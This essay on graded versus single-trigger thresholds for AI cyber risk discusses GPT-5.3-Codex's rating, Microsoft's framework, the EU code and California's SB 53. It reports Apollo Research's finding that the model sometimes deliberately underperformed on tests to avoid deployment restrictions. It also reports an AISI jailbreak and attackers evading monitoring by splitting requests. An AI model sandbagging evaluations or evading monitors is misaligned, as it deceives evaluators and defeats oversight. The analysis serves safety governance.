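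## Where would the threshold sit on a graded scale?

A rating such as "CL1, working exploits for fully patched browsers" describes a system, but its developer also needs a rule for what to do at each level, for instance that any system at CL4 or above needs special protection. Critics of grading can then object that this rule is still a binary trigger, because it sorts every system into one of two groups and the differences between levels within each group have no practical effect.

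The objection is correct for a scale with only one rule, and such a rule can be abrupt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that programming model, released in February 2026, was the first the company treated as High for cyber security. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, did equally well on hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%, a difference of about one challenge out of the 34 OpenAI ran. The gap was wider on simulated networks, where the older model solved 53% of the scenarios and the newer one 80%. But OpenAI said it rated the older model below High because it lacked "operational consistency", which CVE-Bench is supposed to measure.

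### A ladder of safeguards

A scale can have several rules. A developer could attach a further safeguard to each level, as in this invented ladder:

| Level | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond its usual precautions |
| 2 | Monitor how people use the model |
| 3 | Also check users' identities |
| 4 | Also restrict access to approved users |
| 5 | Not release the model |

Suppose evaluators rate a model at Level 3 when it belongs at Level 4. Under the ladder, the developer still monitors use and checks identities, and the only missing safeguard is restricted access. Under a single trigger that imposes all three safeguards at Level 4, the developer applies none of them.

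Errors of this size are likely. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of OpenAI's 15 network scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, but none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Evaluators using different tests could easily give the model different levels.

The benefit of the ladder depends on where evaluators make errors. Suppose each safeguard stops half the attackers who get past the others. The table shows the share of attackers who get through when evaluators rate a model correctly and when they rate it one level too low.

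| True level | Ladder, correct rating | Ladder, one level too low | Single trigger, correct rating | Single trigger, one level too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 100% |

Under the ladder, the three errors let through an extra 50, 25 and 12.5 percentage points of attackers, or 87.5 in total. Under the single trigger, the error at Level 4 alone lets through the same 87.5 points. The difference is that most of the extra attackers under the ladder get through at the lower levels. If damage per attack rises tenfold with each level, and models at each level are equally common, errors under the single trigger cause between five and six times as much extra damage as errors under the ladder. If damage per attack is instead the same at every level, the extra damage is equal.

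The ladder therefore limits the damage from rating errors only if higher levels are more dangerous, and an autonomy scale doesn't guarantee that. A system that finds zero-days for a state's hackers and does nothing else without orders might be at Level 2, where the ladder requires only monitoring. A developer would need a second ladder for skill, and would apply the stricter of the safeguards the two ladders require.

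Even without errors, the ladder gives some protection at Levels 2 and 3, where the single trigger gives none, but it also restricts defenders earlier. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the monitor used for GPT-5.3-Codex caught 89% of the risky responses, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were risky. A similar monitor at Level 2 would interrupt a lot of legitimate work if every flag blocked the user.

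The calculation also assumes that safeguards fail independently, but someone with a convincing false identity might pass both the identity check and the vetting for restricted access.

### The release decision

A Level 5 model that evaluators rate at Level 4 also lacks only one safeguard, but that safeguard would have kept it from the public. If the developer publishes the model's files, anyone can copy them, and correcting the rating later can't bring them back. The critics are right about this step, because the developer either publishes the files or doesn't.

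A developer that keeps the model on its own servers has more options. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users use GPT-5.3-Codex for everyday programming but held back unrestricted access for high-risk cyber work. The company also delayed full API access, which would let other software run the model at scale.

OpenAI also graded the requests. By default, logged-in users could make low-risk requests, such as educational ones, and high-risk requests, such as those involving complex exploitation techniques. Users who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. OpenAI prohibited a third category, harmful actions on other people's systems.

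This scale grades people and uses within a single capability level. Each step is still a yes-or-no decision, but it concerns one user or one kind of request, and OpenAI can reverse it by closing an account. A mistake at one of these steps usually does less harm than a mistaken decision to release a model.

The release decision still matters, because safeguards on a released model can fail. In about 10 hours, AISI developed a jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around safeguards) that worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because its monitoring could still detect people who used such methods.

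### What Europe and Microsoft already grade

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires something like a scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the code must set measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and it is supposed to release a model only when all of the risks the code covers are at acceptable levels. A company can therefore have many tiers, but it uses them to make one decision, whether to release the model.

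Setting the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standard just before a launch, but two companies can still choose different standards and release equally dangerous models. The tiers can also provide warning. METR's template for companies that follow the code includes at least one tier beyond the abilities of a company's current models and an estimate of when the company will reach it, neither of which a single yes-or-no test would require.

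The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February, has four levels for cyber attacks and a separate four for autonomy.

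| Level | Cyber attacks | Autonomy | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour | Usual precautions |
| Medium | Helps a beginner with simple attacks by partly automating tasks such as planning | Does a few hours' work, but a person must deal with complex errors | Usual precautions |
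| High | Helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Does several days' work and corrects complex errors itself, or does most coding at an expert's level | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Helps a beginner exploit major flaws, or helps experts attack hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Further review and safeguards |

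For release decisions, Microsoft's four risk levels reduce to two, with the threshold between Medium and High. After adding safeguards, Microsoft tests the model again and releases it only if its rating has fallen to Low or Medium. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it pauses development and release.

Microsoft has a single threshold for releasing a model but three levels of protection against theft. All its most capable models get basic security. A model rated High needs security that would stop most criminal groups and insiders. A model rated Critical needs the strongest security available, probably including tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.

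Much of the difference between Medium and High on Microsoft's autonomy scale is whether a person or the model handles complex errors, similar to how SAE's levels for cars depend on who provides the fallback. But Microsoft rates autonomy in general work, separately from hacking, and has no rule for a model rated Medium on both scales.

The cyber scale also has a gap. Medium covers planning "but not execution", while High requires attacks that are highly disruptive or destructive. An agent that carried out simple break-ins at small firms all night would exceed the description of Medium without clearly reaching High. Because the release rule falls between those two levels, the scale leaves it unclear whether such an agent could be released.

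### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes autonomy part of a legal definition. The database entry AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things. It might give "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. The third possibility covers hacking:

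> "Engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

The conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The law therefore sets its threshold for weapons at expert help, but its threshold for hacking at the top of an autonomy scale. If a model gave a team of human hackers the exploits for a billion-dollar attack and they directed every step, the attack would seem to fall outside this part of the definition. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably fall outside it too, however much damage it had done, because people approved each serious action.

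The law doesn't define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight counts. On a literal reading, a gang leader who watched an attack and approved each theft would be providing human supervision, which could take the attack outside the definition even though it would do nothing for the victims. A court might instead decide that oversight means supervision by someone trying to prevent harm. Until one does, the difference between COAST's CL4 and CL5 could have legal consequences.

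SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and to follow their own published frameworks. It therefore allows a graded scale but doesn't require one, and it sets no level at which a company must withhold a model. Cyber attacks are one of the risks that Anthropic assesses in tiers under its framework for complying with the law. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic treats the extent of automation as potentially relevant alongside the criteria in its voluntary policy.

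Companies can change their thresholds if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders have few ways to check whether companies follow them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General.

The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so its phrase about human oversight could remain even if the rest of the law is updated as technology changes.

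The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models too. OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and CAISI ran its own cyber tests and used the model to find previously unknown bugs. OpenAI mentioned no level or pass mark in its account of the work. Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy proposal that Congress should override state AI laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and only in specific areas such as testing for catastrophic risks. Congress would then have to decide which test results should lead to which restrictions.

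### Developers test one level and attackers choose another

A developer can test a model's capability level before release, but each attacker chooses the operational level. Most still choose one well below the maximum. Microsoft reports that people still meaningfully direct most of the complex intrusions it has observed, even though models can complete whole simulated attacks in tests. Microsoft also describes an early July 2026 attack, which the security company Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, as the first documented case of automated ransomware extortion. If AI ran the whole operation, JADEPUFFER may have been the first complete attack by AI, before the Hugging Face break-in.

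A rule that applies before release has to use the model's capability level, because nobody has used the model in an attack yet. Most people will give the model less autonomy than it can handle, but the capability level is still reasonable for a safeguard because an attacker who wants many more victims has good reason to use all the autonomy available.

However, the capability level is hard to establish. CAISI found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after at least 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work, so a shorter test would have underrated it. The EU code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, so they also have to anticipate what software others will build around a model. Microsoft allows for this by testing models with tools and in teams of agents, and by repeating its initial screening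 at least every six months.

Because users can often switch off approval gates, a threshold between CL4 and CL5 makes sense only for systems whose developers keep control of the gates. For software that anyone can modify, a regulator could set the threshold at CL3, where the system starts choosing its own next step, or at the ability to write new attack tools. Users can't add either ability just by changing a setting.

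Once a model is in use, its developer can partly observe the operational level. OpenAI tracks each account's risky activity over time and can warn, restrict or ban its owner. An attacker can respond by splitting a campaign into small requests that look harmless, a risk that OpenAI describes as "under-studied". Splitting the campaign lowers the operational level, because the attacker has to choose the steps and combine the results. By the labour formula, an attacker who drops from 90% AI labour to 50% can run only a fifth as many operations. Monitoring could therefore reduce the scale of attacks even when it misses individual attackers, though it would do much less to stop a team that needs one good exploit.

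### Staying just below the line

Any legal threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. "Level 2+" cars can become very capable and still remain outside California's permit rules, which partly supports this worry. It doesn't establish that carmakers held back their designs to avoid the rules. These cars also keep a real safeguard, because a driver supervises them.

If the threshold sat between CL4 and CL5, an AI developer could get below it by adding an approval gate that users can remove. The gate would lower the system's rating but hardly reduce the danger from criminals. Evaluators can prevent this by testing the system with every removable gate switched off. They would have more trouble with a company that tested its model with too few tokens or described the results favourably.

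The best evidence from cyber rules is a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. The group argued that a model rated High for cyber needed safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were required only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording seemed clear to him.

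OpenAI interprets its cyber rule as including an autonomy threshold, but it had no robust test for that threshold, so it relied on substitute measures and its own experts' judgement. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about cyber skill. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out High cyber ability, but it decided that the extra safeguards weren't required because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. Applying the cyber standard to autonomy would have required OpenAI to rule out long-range autonomy before leaving out the safeguards.

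The case shows that a company can place its own model below an autonomy threshold when nobody has a reliable way to measure autonomy. It doesn't prove that OpenAI chose its interpretation to avoid the safeguards or that it broke the law. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, although it acknowledged that this would not prevent harm. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

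Models may also deliberately underperform on tests to stay below a threshold. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report this behaviour on cyber tests, but if it occurred there, it could lower a model's rating without the developer's knowledge.

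A ladder weakens these incentives but doesn't remove them. In the invented example, getting a Level 4 model rated Level 3 would let a company avoid three safeguards under the single trigger but only one under the ladder. The incentive would remain strong at the step from Level 4 to Level 5, because the company could sell a model rated Level 4 but not one rated Level 5.

### Putting the line on a probability

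As an alternative to yes-or-no thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones influence which others. Each variable has several possible states, whose probabilities add up to 1. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the rest.

An autonomy rating would be one variable among many. The researchers give the example that a model's autonomy can influence how far attacks scale. In their main illustration, of phishing, the variables include how convincing the messages are, who the attackers are, how many messages the defences catch and how quickly the defenders adapt.

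A small invented network shows how the calculation works. It has two inputs, whether a model can attack without approval and whether it writes expert exploits, and one output, the chance of a serious attack within a year. If the inputs are independent, the formula is

P(H) = Σ P(H | a, s) × P(a) × P(s)

where H is a serious attack, a is the state of autonomy and s is the state of skill. The sum covers all four combinations. Suppose evaluators think there is a 60% chance that the model can work without approval and a 30% chance that it writes expert exploits, and experts estimate the following risks:

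| | Ordinary exploits | Expert exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs approval** | 1% | 10% |
| **No approval needed** | 4% | 30% |

The overall probability of a serious attack is about 8.6%. It rises to 22% if a new test proves that the model writes expert exploits, but only to about 12% if the test instead proves that the model can work without approval. The network can therefore combine skill and autonomy without simply adding or multiplying their scores. It would also rate the expert system that needs approval as more dangerous than the crude autonomous one, as long as the experts' estimates were right.

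Evaluators could also see how far a model was from a threshold and which improvement would bring it closer. Jackson and colleagues suggest setting intermediate limits, much like the steps of a ladder, to warn that a model is approaching a threshold.

The network still needs a threshold. Jackson and colleagues suggest output states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable, and they want thresholds to trigger decisions such as restricting a release or halting development. If a regulator required action at 10%, the model in the example would fall just below the threshold. The researchers accept that the network can't determine where "intolerable" begins, calling this "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

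A threshold based on probability has one important advantage over one based on autonomy level, because it concerns the harm that people want to prevent. It would also apply equally to skill and to whole operations. But it is easier to dispute. If the experts in the example raised their highest estimate from 30% to 40%, the overall probability would rise from 8.6% to 10.4% and cross the 10% threshold, although the model hadn't changed. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could dispute that estimate instead of redesigning its product.

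Reliable estimates will be hard to get because data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, experts disagree about the threats, and security companies may exaggerate them in their reports to increase sales. Jackson and colleagues propose giving more weight to experts who are more confident and updating the estimates as real data arrives. They also suggest checking whether a network given the earlier evidence would have predicted incidents such as the 2025 espionage campaign. Until a network has passed such tests, a regulator could use it to decide what to investigate, but would have trouble defending a ban based on the difference between 9% and 11%.
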